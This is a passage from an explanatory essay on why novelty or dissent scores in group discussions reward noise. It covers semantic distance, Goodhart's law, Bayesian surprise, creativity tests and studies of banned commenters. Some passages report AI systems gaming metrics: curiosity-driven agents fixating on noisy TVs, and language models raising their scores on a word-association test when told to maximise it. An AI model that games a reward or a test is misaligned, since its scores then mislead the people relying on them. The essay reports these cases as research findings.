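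Nonsense made from the meeting's own words might instead score low. Jina AI, which makes embedding models, reports that the embeddings of shuffled sentences stay close to those of the originals. One of its models gave "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" a cosine similarity of 0.988. A shuffled copy of an earlier comment would therefore probably score low, but so would a correction that reversed who had done what to whom.

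### Repairs from creativity research

Psychologists have used semantic distance for years to score the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object such as a box. Their scores have the same length problem. *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the word vectors together makes the score depend on how many words an answer has, though removing filler words such as "the" and "have" reduces the effect. The bias usually lowers the scores of longer answers, which human raters tend to prefer.

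In *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, Yu, Beaty and colleagues propose maximum associative distance (MAD), which scores an answer by the distance between the prompt object and the word in the answer furthest from it. For the answer "breakdance platform" to the prompt "box", the score is the distance between "breakdance" and "box". "Platform" is closer to "box", but it doesn't lower the score.

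In three datasets with 447 participants in total, participants' MAD scores correlated with human ratings of creativity at 0.74, 0.67 and 0.50. An established method that multiplies the word vectors reached 0.61, 0.53 and 0.40. Part of MAD's advantage came from a longer list of filler words, since the multiplication method reached 0.68, 0.58 and 0.43 with the same list.

These figures combine all of a participant's answers, but a moderator's bonus would depend on single comments. For single answers of more than one word, the correlation was 0.29 for MAD and about zero for multiplication.

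MAD would also be easy to exploit in a meeting. Adding a word can never lower the maximum, so a resident could repeat the safety argument, add "lantern" and get a higher score. The method measures distance from the prompt, not from earlier answers, and relies on the task to keep answers relevant. The participants were thinking of creative uses for a box. If the prompt were "street", the highest scores would go to the comments with the least to do with streets.

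Beaty and colleagues also recommend correcting for the number of ideas a person produces, for example by using only the highest-scoring one. A moderator who did this would reward each resident's highest-scoring comment instead of their total, which would remove the incentive to post repeatedly but still encourage residents to post one very strange comment.

Semantic distance does less well on more complex ideas. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), three embedding models were used to score the novelty of scientific ideas, and their scores correlated with experts' scores at only 0.16 to 0.33. A method that compared separate components of each idea did better.

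### Comparing claims

A further method compares claims by their logical relations instead of by distances. A language model first breaks a comment into separate claims. The same model or another one then checks each claim against those already on record. An earlier claim entails a new one if the new one must be true whenever the earlier one is. It contradicts the new one if they can't both be true. Otherwise the two are neutral. A simple novelty score is the share of a comment's claims that no earlier claim entails, with a separate count of contradictions.

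NovaScore, one of ten systems tested in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), extracts small units of content from a document and compares them with earlier documents by entailment. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) includes a measure that uses entailment to group texts with the same meaning. Grouping the record this way could make twenty versions of the safety argument count as one claim.

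Entailment has a direction, whereas the cosine distance between two statements is the same whichever comes first. "Two cyclists were hit at the school crossing last winter" entails that there has been an accident at the crossing, but the general statement doesn't entail the specific one. The detail about the cyclists therefore still counts as new if the general statement comes first, while the general statement adds nothing if it comes second.

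The main advantage of language models over embeddings is that they handle contradiction better. *ArguAgent* (2026), a tool that groups pupils for classroom debates, first clustered their answers with embeddings, but "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" were scored as highly similar. Using a language model to extract the pupils' claims handled such opposites more reliably. *ArguAgent* describes its check of this method, against one person's coding of 200 answers, as preliminary.

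The vector can also include stance. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) lists the concepts relevant to a debate and gives each argument a value on each concept, −1 if it is against, 0 if neutral and 1 if in favour. If the concepts are the closure's benefits for safety and for trade, the majority's argument is (1, 0), a flat denial is (−1, 0) and the May figures are (0, −1). The denial is now opposite the majority's argument instead of close to it, and the May figures are an objection on a different point.

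Two people can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) measures how much two arguments overlap in their premises and in the consequences of their conclusions. A resident who supported the closure because of air pollution would get credit for a new premise.

Random words make no claim, so they should score zero unless the language model invents a claim for them. The complaint that the library has cut its Saturday hours is harder to exclude. Nothing said about the street entails or contradicts it, so it counts as entirely new. If trade hasn't come up yet, the May figures and the false claim that almost every customer drives also count as entirely new.

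## Why noise can score higher than useful dissent

Under every measure described so far, a comment unrelated to the street can outscore the May figures. A better embedding model or a longer list of topics would prevent some of these cases. But part of the problem would remain even with a perfect measure of distance, because noise can be further from the group's other comments than a useful comment, which has to bear on the group's question.

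### Selecting the most distant comments

A useful objection to the closure has to be about the street, its shops, its deliveries or its traffic. The other residents have been talking about much the same things, so a useful comment can only be so far from the baseline. Random words can be further away because they don't have to address the question.

More dimensions make this worse. Suppose all possible comments are points in a ball of radius 1 centred on the baseline, and the useful ones lie within 0.5 of the centre. That inner region takes up a quarter of the space in two dimensions, but only 0.5¹⁰, or less than a thousandth, in ten. If noise were spread evenly across the ten-dimensional ball, more than 99.9% of it would be further from the baseline than any useful comment. Real noise isn't spread evenly (nonsense made from the meeting's own words may land close to the baseline), so this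 example exaggerates the problem, but most embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

Some useful comments do get high scores. Suppose a moderator pays a bonus for every contribution that scores above a cutoff, and 1% of repetitions, 20% of useful dissents and 60% of noise items do. The last column shows what happens if the payment attracts 300 more noise items.

| Kind | Contributions | Share that passes | Selected | Selected if noise rises to 400 |
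|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 800 | 1% | 8 | 8 |
| Useful dissent | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Noise | 100 | 60% | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 88 | 268 |

At first, the cutoff raises the share of useful dissents from 10% of all contributions to 23% of those selected (20 of 88), because it removes nearly all the repetitions. But it also raises the share of noise from 10% to 68% and excludes 80 of the 100 useful dissents.

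Once the payment has attracted more noise, only 20 of the 268 selected contributions (7.5%) are useful. Useful dissents now make up 7.7% of all 1,300 contributions, so the moderator would do slightly better by selecting at random.

A stricter cutoff lowers the useful share of the contributions that pass. Suppose the scores of each kind of contribution follow bell curves of equal width, and there are still only 100 noise items. Raising the cutoff by one standard deviation leaves about 26 contributions, of which three are useful. Raising it by two leaves about four, and usually none of them is useful. Lowering it by half a standard deviation raises the useful share only from 23% to 26%.

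These figures are invented, and the result depends on the amount of noise. If the meeting had five noise items instead of 100, the 31 selected contributions would include 20 useful ones. A novelty score might therefore work tolerably well as a private research tool among people who are trying to help, but fail once the moderator announces that it determines their pay.

### Three forms of Goodhart's law

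Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, and three of them occur in the street meeting.

The regressional form can occur even when everyone behaves well. If a score equals usefulness plus some error, selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect can be fairly harmless. In their simple model, where the error follows a bell curve, contributions with high scores are still more useful than average, though less useful than their scores suggest.

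In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Among comments about the street, those further from the baseline may well be more useful, since the detail about the cyclists is further from it than a repetition and the May figures are further still. Beyond a certain distance, though, a comment is probably no longer about the street. A designer who had tested the score only on sensible comments would not have seen the relationship reverse.

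The adversarial form arises when other people respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The rise from 100 noise items to 400 is a cobra effect. It doesn't require malice, because residents may notice that odd remarks earn more than careful ones. A troll who already wanted attention can also exploit the score, and would do so without payment if a high score put a comment at the top of the page.

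How much damage selection does depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal (here, usefulness) and ξ is the error. If both follow bell curves and usefulness varies more than the error, then the average usefulness of contributions above a high cutoff m is approximately

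E[G | M > m] ≈ m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Here *a* is the variance of usefulness, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. With *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, three quarters of a very high score reflects usefulness. Raising the cutoff keeps helping, although the correlation between score and usefulness among the selected contributions shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

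The outcome changes if very large errors are much more common than very useful contributions. In another of their examples, the average usefulness of contributions scoring above a cutoff m falls in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a smaller k means more frequent extreme errors. With k = 3, doubling the cutoff cuts average usefulness to a quarter. The example assumes that large errors tend to accompany low usefulness, which reasonably describes random words, since they are very distant and useless.

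If the error is instead unrelated to usefulness, the damage can be milder. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which raising it does harm.

These results about ever-higher cutoffs apply most directly to scores without an upper limit, such as summed surprisal, which a resident can always raise by adding more words. Jensen–Shannon divergence and cosine distance have upper limits, but the library complaint still ranked first on both.

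### When an unusual guess improves the group's answer

One mathematical result seems to favour paying for difference. Suppose the residents estimate how many customers reach the shops by car on a Saturday morning. The true number is t, their guesses are g_1 … g_n, and the group adopts the average, ḡ. Each person's error splits into two parts:

g_i − t = (g_i − ḡ) + (ḡ − t).

Squaring both sides gives the squares of the two parts plus a cross term, 2(g_i − ḡ)(ḡ − t). Averaged over the whole group, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

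(ḡ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (g_i − t)² − (1/n) Σ (g_i − ḡ)².

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a weighted version for committees of neural networks and concluded, "We want the networks to disagree!" They added the condition that the extra disagreement must not increase the individual errors.

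The condition matters a lot. Suppose the true number is 100 and the first three guesses are 98, 102 and 106. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth guess.

| Fourth guess | Distance from old average | New average | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 102 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 12 | 99 | 36 | 35 | 1 |
| 114 | 12 | 105 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
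| 150 | 48 | 114 | 636 | 440 | 196 |

The guess of 90 is worse than any of the first three, yet it cuts the group's squared error from 4 to 1. It helps more than a guess of exactly 100, which would leave a squared error of 2.25, because it offsets the others' tendency to guess too high. This is a reason to tolerate mistaken dissent.

The benefit of the guess of 90 doesn't justify scoring guesses by their distance from the old average. The guess of 150 is four times as far from that average as 90 is, and it raises the group's squared error to 196. The guess of 114 is as far away as 90 and adds the same spread, but it increases the error. Only guesses between 86 and 102 reduce the error, and nobody can work out that range without knowing the true number.

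Rewarding the spread is tempting because anyone can calculate it without knowing the answer. The debate filter in *Hear Both Sides* assumes that participants are equally reliable. That may be reasonable for copies of similar AI models that are all trying to answer correctly, but it is a poor assumption about people who earn more by being unusual.

Krogh and Vedelsby also found a safer use for disagreement, which is to choose new training examples. The group's squared error can't be negative, so the average individual squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore means that somebody is badly wrong, but it doesn't show who. They had five networks make predictions for 800 random inputs, found the input on which the predictions differed most, and added its correct value to the training data. Networks trained this way made smaller errors than networks trained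 on randomly chosen examples. In the street meeting, this would mean sending someone to count the cars when the guesses differ widely, instead of giving a prize for the most extreme guess.

Groups can also protect themselves by using the median, the middle value, instead of the average. With 150 as the fourth guess, the median is 104 and its squared error is only 16. The identity applies only to numbers that a group averages. People in a discussion can often ignore a silly remark, but a bonus based on distance would still reward it.

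### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal measures how improbable a message is. Bayesian surprise measures how much the message changes a listener's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the KL divergence between the listener's beliefs after the message and before it:

B = Σ P(h | D) log₂ [P(h | D) / P(h)].

The sum runs over the hypotheses h that the listener is considering, and D is the message. P(h) is the listener's probability for h before hearing the message, and P(h | D) is the probability after.

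Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference with television snow, the random black and white dots on a set that has no signal. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) works through the example. The first frame of snow is surprising in both senses, because it is improbable and the viewer learns from it that something is broken. The viewer learns nothing more from later frames, although each has a new random pattern that nobody could have predicted.

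Suppose the viewer gave a 1% chance to a fault before the snow appeared and a 99% chance afterwards. The first frame then has a Bayesian surprise of 6.5 bits. A later frame that only makes the viewer more certain of the fault can add at most about 0.01 bits on this question. Over time, Itti and Baldi write, snow is "the most boring of all television programs". But its surprisal stays the same. If the screen has 10,000 dots, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 10,000 bits for as long as the set stays on.

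Researchers who build curious AI agents know this as the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may keep watching a source of randomness and stop exploring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. More observation can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

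Rewarding unpredictability can be worse than rewarding nothing. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), agents learned to predict a simulated environment that was partly random. The agent rewarded for its prediction errors failed completely. An agent trained with a later refinement of that reward did much better, but ended with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

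Bayesian surprise fits the street meeting much better than surprisal does. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that closing the street would seriously harm the shops, and judges the May figures to be six times as likely if this is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, so the probability becomes 60% and the Bayesian surprise is 0.55 bits.

In the earlier example, the random words had a total surprisal of 93 bits, slightly more than the May figures. But the random words are equally improbable whether or not the closure would harm the shops, so they leave the resident's probability at 20% and have a Bayesian surprise of zero. The library complaint also scores zero, as does repeating a point the resident has already taken into account.

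These zeros depend on which hypotheses the designer includes. Hearing "Lantern seventeen of copper drift wheat below" might well change the resident's beliefs about the speaker's health, just as the first frame of snow changes the viewer's beliefs about the television. If the listener's hypotheses covered the library, the complaint about Saturday hours would score highly. The score excludes noise only if someone first restricts it to beliefs about the closure.

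Bayesian surprise is also hard to calculate. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats it as the ideal reward for a curious agent, but notes that it is usually intractable because calculating it requires updating beliefs about every environment the agent might be in. Approximations can mislead when data are noisy. When *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) replaced a simulated system's outputs with random digits, two versions of Bayesian surprise, one cumulative and one with a rolling window, moved steadily in opposite directions.

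Itti and Baldi's evidence is about attention. They recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips, and 72% of the movements went to places that their model rated as more surprising than average. The model used simple visual features such as colour and motion. The result suggests that Bayesian surprise is a good guide to what people notice, but people also notice things that aren't useful, such as insults.

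A credulous listener creates a more serious problem. Suppose the resident believes the false claim that almost every customer drives, and goes from 20% to 90% certain that the closure would harm the shops. The Bayesian surprise is 1.65 bits, three times that of the May figures. When a neighbour corrects the error and the resident returns to 20%, the correction scores another 1.97 bits. Two people could repeat the claim and the correction for as long as the resident kept believing them, earning a combined bonus of 3.6 bits each time while the resident ended up back at 20%.

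Bayes' theorem offers a partial defence. Listeners who think a speaker would make the same claim whether or not it was true should not change their minds. But once the moderator pays people for changing others' minds, listeners can reasonably suspect this of every speaker, including the one with the May figures. The residents would need some way to check a claim before the moderator paid for it.

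Bayesian surprise measures how far beliefs move, regardless of whether they move towards the truth. Its average over all the messages a speaker might send is the mutual information between the message and the answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Some payment schemes use this quantity.

### When randomness helps

Experiments provide good evidence that a little noise can help a group. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. The group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, had five minutes, and earned more if the group finished sooner.

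Groups often got stuck. A clash could remain in the network even when every player already had the colour least common among their neighbours, so nobody could improve matters by changing only their own colour. To escape, somebody had to switch to a colour that looked wrong given their neighbours' colours.

In most of the networks, Shirado and Christakis replaced three people with bots, without telling the other participants. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour that reduced clashes with its neighbours, if it could. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked one of the three colours at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones, which made nine combinations of noise and position.

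Groups did better when bots with 10% noise held the best-connected positions. Seventeen of these 20 groups solved the puzzle in time, compared with 20 of the 30 all-human groups, and the median time fell from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position differed significantly from the all-human groups. One significant result in nine comparisons could be due to chance, but an overall test also found differences between the conditions (p = 0.024), and the bots helped most where the puzzle had few solutions, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

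The players' behaviour suggests why the amount of noise mattered. In the best-connected positions, bots with no noise reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30% noise shortened the unresolvable clashes but created more clashes overall, and even players far from them began to act more erratically. Only bots with 10% noise reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the unresolvable ones. In a further experiment with 340 people, the benefits were similar when players knew they were playing with bots.

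Several features of this game are missing from most discussions. A random choice was always one of three legal colours, so it could be part of the solution. A bad choice did very little harm because the bot could reverse it 1.5 seconds later. The game also stopped as soon as the group had a correct answer, whereas a street meeting gets no signal when it reaches the right decision.

The experimenters also fixed the amount of noise in advance. A novelty bonus would encourage each participant to produce more noise, and in this game there was no significant gain at 30% noise. The experiment supports adding a small, controlled amount of randomness where a group can easily test the results. For example, the council might choose closure hours at random for a few trial weeks and compare the shops' takings. The results don't support paying residents according to how unusual their comments are.

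In a later experiment, the benefit came from more purposeful bots. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a game in which each could pay to benefit others. Bots that intervened in people's choices of partner raised the cooperation rate from 60.4% to 79.4% and did better than the other strategies tested.

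### When mistaken dissent helps

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, gives a different reason to tolerate error. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority's power over individuals lies in its unanimity. Experiments show that a single challenger, even one who is wrong, frees other people to disagree by breaking that unanimity.

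On this account, much of the benefit comes from what the listeners do next. The resident who wrongly says that almost every customer drives may make someone else more willing to mention the May figures. That is a good reason not to punish honest mistakes, but it doesn't justify rewarding random words or the library complaint, since neither breaks the group's unanimity about closing the street.

Nemeth's experiments also suggest that sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers wrote arguments in advance and showed them to each participant as if they came from three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award.

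When person B dissented, some participants learned that this was B's real opinion. Others learned that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who agreed with the assigned position and one who disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

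Any novelty measure based on text would have given Person B the same score whether B was sincere or playing a part, because the words were identical, even though the effect on listeners differed. That difference also suggests that an AI devil's advocate may do less good than its arguments deserve if people know it is only playing a role.

A bonus for dissent might even make sincere dissent less convincing. If residents know that the moderator pays more for comments that disagree with the majority, they have reason to suspect that the trader with the May figures is disagreeing for the money. Paying residents a flat amount to write down their views before hearing anyone else's would avoid this, because they would earn the same whether they agreed or disagreed and would gain nothing by exaggerating.

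## Tests with random answers and disruptive posters

The street meeting example uses invented numbers, so it can show how a score goes wrong but not how often. Some real evidence comes from psychologists, who have given points for unusual answers since the 1960s and have tested what happens when people or computers answer at random. More comes from the records of large news sites, which show what disruptive users posted before moderators banned them.

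Some of these studies compare a contribution with a group baseline, as the moderator's bonus would. Others compare it with the prompt that everyone was answering, or with the other items on the same person's list, so their results are less directly relevant to the bonus.

### A point for an answer nobody else gave

Rarity scoring, also called uniqueness scoring, is the simplest novelty score with a group baseline. For example, participants might list unusual uses for a brick. The researchers pool all the answers and give one point to each answer that only one person gave, and zero to the rest. The participants answer separately, so the group is a sample of strangers rather than people in a discussion. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, trace the method to Wallach and Kogan (1965).

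The rule does not exclude nonsense. Silvia and colleagues mention several awkward cases, including an incomprehensible answer about a "thing that hangs on a tree trunk", which qualifies for a point because nobody else gave it.

Researchers often remove such answers by hand. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* works through hypothetical uses for a cardboard box in a sample of 143 people. A sieve, a basketball hoop and a tool for measuring a room each earn a point because only one person suggests each use. "Feed the box to your car" earns nothing, but only because the scorer excludes inadequate answers before counting. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* describes two rounds of removal. The researchers took out nonsensical answers before three judges rated the rest, then dropped any idea that at least two judges had called nonsense.

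Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, write that researchers commonly drop bizarre answers, and object that this makes a supposedly objective score depend on somebody's opinion. They ask, "bizarre according to whom?" The practice also limits what can be learned about noise from the creativity literature. If researchers have already removed the nonsense, a good correlation between rarity and creativity doesn't show how the nonsense would have scored. A moderator who rewarded rare comments would need a similar filter to keep "Lantern seventeen of copper drift wheat below" from earning a bonus.

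Rarity is a weak guide to quality even among answers that people put some effort into. *Mathematical Creativity in Adults* compared the rarity of answers to four kinds of mathematical task with judges' ratings of their originality, and found correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. Common answers hardly ever got very high ratings, but many rare answers didn't either.

Sample size causes a separate problem. If a share p of people would give some answer, a person who gives it in a sample of N people is the only one to do so with probability

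(1 − p)^(N − 1).

Suppose 2% of people would think of grinding a brick into pigment. In a sample of 20, someone who suggests it has a 68% chance of getting the point for a unique answer. Adding 200 people cuts the chance to about 1%, although the idea is no worse. Silvia and colleagues use the same sample sizes to explain why large samples appear less creative. A string of random words has almost no chance of a duplicate in a sample of any size, so enlarging the sample takes points away from sensible ideas but not from nonsense.

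The Torrance Tests, a widely used set of creativity tests, avoid the penalty by giving points for any answer that isn't on a fixed list of unoriginal ones. The baseline then doesn't depend on the sample, but under this rule gibberish would also earn points.

Small samples have the opposite weakness, because they can't establish that an answer is rare. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates that if 2% of a sample give an answer, the sample needs at least 200 people before a researcher can be reasonably confident that the true share is below 5%. If only one of 30 residents at a meeting raises an objection, as many as 15% of similar people, including those who stayed at home, might raise it too. That figure is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval and assumes the 30 are a random sample.

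Rarity scores also reward people for giving more answers, because researchers usually add up the points. In a reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's data, the number of unique answers correlated at 0.89 with the total number of answers. The *Rejoinder* points out that counting every answer given by fewer than 5% or 10% of people doesn't help much, because each extra answer is another chance to fall below the cutoff. *Assessing creativity with divergent thinking tasks* (2008) proposed having judges rate every answer but scoring only the two that each participant picks as best. This removes most of the gain from quantity, but it replaces the rarity score with human judgement.

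### Telling people to answer at random

Participants produce nonsense by accident in rarity scoring, but Heinen and Johnson (2018) asked for random answers. They showed participants a noun and told them to respond with a common, random or creative verb. For the noun "street", a common answer might be "cross" and a random one "marinate". The score was the semantic distance between the noun and the verb, so the baseline was the prompt.

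Beaty and colleagues report that common answers were closest to the noun, random answers were the most distant, and creative answers fell in between. Human ratings were similar. Nakajima and colleagues report that random answers ranked highest on novelty and lowest on appropriateness, defined as how understandable the link to the noun was. People who were trying to be creative avoided the most distant words, apparently because they also wanted their answers to make sense, although nobody had told them to balance novelty with appropriateness.

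A participant paid by distance would therefore earn the most by ignoring the creative instruction and following the random one. The distance measure still worked roughly as intended, since it correlated more strongly with ratings of originality than with ratings of creativity or appropriateness.

Applying the result to a group baseline takes some extra reasoning. A verb that is far from the noun has, almost by definition, little to do with it, so the experiment partly shows that random answers are irrelevant. Random answers would also be far from the group's earlier answers if most of those stayed close to the prompt, which is likely in a meeting about one street. It is less likely in a long discussion that has already covered several subjects, where a random remark may happen to resemble something said an hour ago.

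### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task, the test of listing unrelated nouns mentioned earlier, removes the prompt as well. People name ten nouns, and the scorer usually keeps the first seven valid ones. Seven words make 21 pairs. The score is 100 times the average cosine distance between them:

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(v_i, v_j)), summed over all i ≠ j.

Here v_i is the embedding of the i-th word and n is the number of words kept. The baseline is the contributor's own list. A score of 80 means the average cosine between the words is 0.2.

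In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) gave the task to five language models and compared their scores with those of 8,572 people. GPT-4, then the strongest of these models, scored 89.1 and beat 96% of the people. Chen and Ding also tested a simple algorithm that drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. It outscored most of the people and most of the models.

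Some of that advantage came from rare words. WordNet contains many obscure nouns, and Chen and Ding scored the lists with GloVe, which favours rare words. Lists with rarer words scored higher, whether they were written by people or drawn at random. When Chen and Ding controlled for word rarity, GPT-4's lead over the average person also shrank.

Nakajima and colleagues used Sentence-BERT and found that no model family outscored random nouns, so the older word vectors can't be the whole explanation. They compared 500 random lists drawn from WordNet with 500 answers from each model at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and the result was the same at every setting.

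In a second comparison, which is closer to announcing a bonus, they gave the same models a prompt that named the test and told them to maximise its score, without explaining how the scoring worked. Most model families scored higher than they had under the ordinary instruction to name words that differ. The models' training data had presumably included descriptions of the test, so identifying it in the prompt raised their scores without giving them new abilities or changing the words available to them. Residents who read an article about how the moderator calculates its bonus might also score higher, although an experiment on language models can't show how many would.

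These random lists are more constrained than random comments, because the scorer discards anything that isn't a real English noun. The studies therefore show that a random choice among real nouns scores well, but they don't test typed gibberish. The task also has no topic, so no word can be off topic. Nakajima and colleagues addressed this by designing a version in which every word must relate to a cue.

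A score that random words can win may still have some value. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) tested 55 language models and checked whether the scores predicted the models' results on separate creative tasks. On three benchmarks of creative writing, the correlations were 0.49, 0.61 and 0.76. More capable models tend to write better and might also score better on any test, so Schapiro and colleagues removed the part of the writing results that a general test of knowledge and reasoning could predict. The correlations with what remained were still 0.39, 0.68 and 0.53. No other test in the study passed both checks on all three writing benchmarks.

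The same study shows that an algorithm can easily score well on the task without having ideas or being able to write a story. A greedy algorithm, which takes whichever next step looks best at the time, averaged 94.1 by working directly from embedding distances, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

The two findings are compatible because all 55 models were trying to answer in the ordinary way, and among them a higher score went with better writing. If the pool had included a program that picks nouns out of a dictionary, that program would have scored near the top on the word task and at the bottom on the writing benchmarks, and the correlation would have dropped. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law again. A novelty score can work for the contributors it was tested on but fail for a new kind of contributor, and rewarding high scores may attract that kind.

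The evidence in people is also weaker than the test's popularity suggests. Schapiro and colleagues note that its scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the alternate uses task. Scores on that task correlate at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements that people report. These correlations are weak evidence that the test can predict which comment will help a meeting.

The study also found that the word task didn't predict how varied a model's answers were when it responded to the same open-ended request many times, which matters for the choice of baseline. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4,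 while the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

If 40 AI participants at a meeting each handed in one of those lists, a score based on each participant's own list would rate all of them as highly original. With a group baseline, "quasar" would count as a repeat from the second list onwards. Studies based on personal lists therefore can't show how repetitive a group becomes, and a designer who validated a score on single lists could miss the repetition entirely.

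### Users whom moderators later banned

Moderators of public discussions mostly deal with disruptive posters, not random nouns. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) studied comments under articles on the news site CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN. The data covered 18 months, 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts. The study compared what permanently banned users had written before their bans with the posts of users who were never banned.

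Banned users post far more than others, so to make the comparison fair, Cheng and colleagues paired each one with a never-banned user who had posted about as much and about as often. They also left out anyone whose posts contained links, to exclude advertisers. That left 10,476 banned users on CNN, 736 on Breitbart and 660 on IGN.

For each post, they calculated the cosine similarity between its words and those of the previous three posts in the same thread, then averaged the results for each user. This is a simple novelty score with a group baseline, except that lower values mean more novelty. Banned users' posts were less similar to the thread on all three sites.

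The differences were small, at 0.25 standard deviations on CNN, 0.30 on IGN and 0.20 on Breitbart. If the averages follow bell curves, a random banned user would be more distant than a random never-banned user about 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both groups wrote posts of about the same length, so the length effects that distort many distance scores probably don't explain the gap.

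A distance bonus would thus slightly favor people whom moderators later banned, but most of the money would go to others. CNN's moderators banned 3.3% of users. If the same gap of 0.25 held across the whole site, and a bonus went to everyone whose average distance exceeded that of 95% of ordinary users, only about 5% of the winners would be later-banned users.

The number of posts would matter much more than their distance. A typical banned user on CNN wrote 264 posts, compared with 22 for the average user. Suppose posts were scored singly and 5% of ordinary posts earned a bonus. If the gap of 0.25 applied to single posts too, which probably exaggerates it, about 8% of the banned users' posts would earn one. The typical banned user would then collect about 21 bonuses and the average user about one. Greater distance accounts for a factor of 1.6 in that difference, and the larger number of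 posts for a factor of 12. Capping the number of bonuses per person would remove most of this advantage without changing the score.

The banned users also received more replies than their matched counterparts, by at least 0.16 standard deviations. The same was true when Cheng and colleagues counted the whole chain of posts that followed, not only the direct replies. The banned users wrote more posts in each thread they joined, too. Replies are a form of uptake, so a moderator who tried to correct the novelty score by rewarding replies would reward these users a second time.

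Other signals identify disruptive users much better than distance does. Cheng and colleagues built a model that combined features of the text with users' activity, the community's reactions and moderators' earlier decisions. Based on users' first five to ten posts, it ranked a user who was later banned as riskier than one who was not in more than 80% of pairs. The correlation between a post's similarity to its thread and the chance that moderators deleted it was −0.08, so similarity alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation in deletions.

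### Who else scores as distant

Moderators decide whom to ban, and their judgement can be wrong or unfair. Someone who disagrees with most of Breitbart's readers may use different words from theirs and may also be more likely to annoy the moderators. If so, part of the measured distance would come from the kind of dissent that a novelty bonus is supposed to protect.

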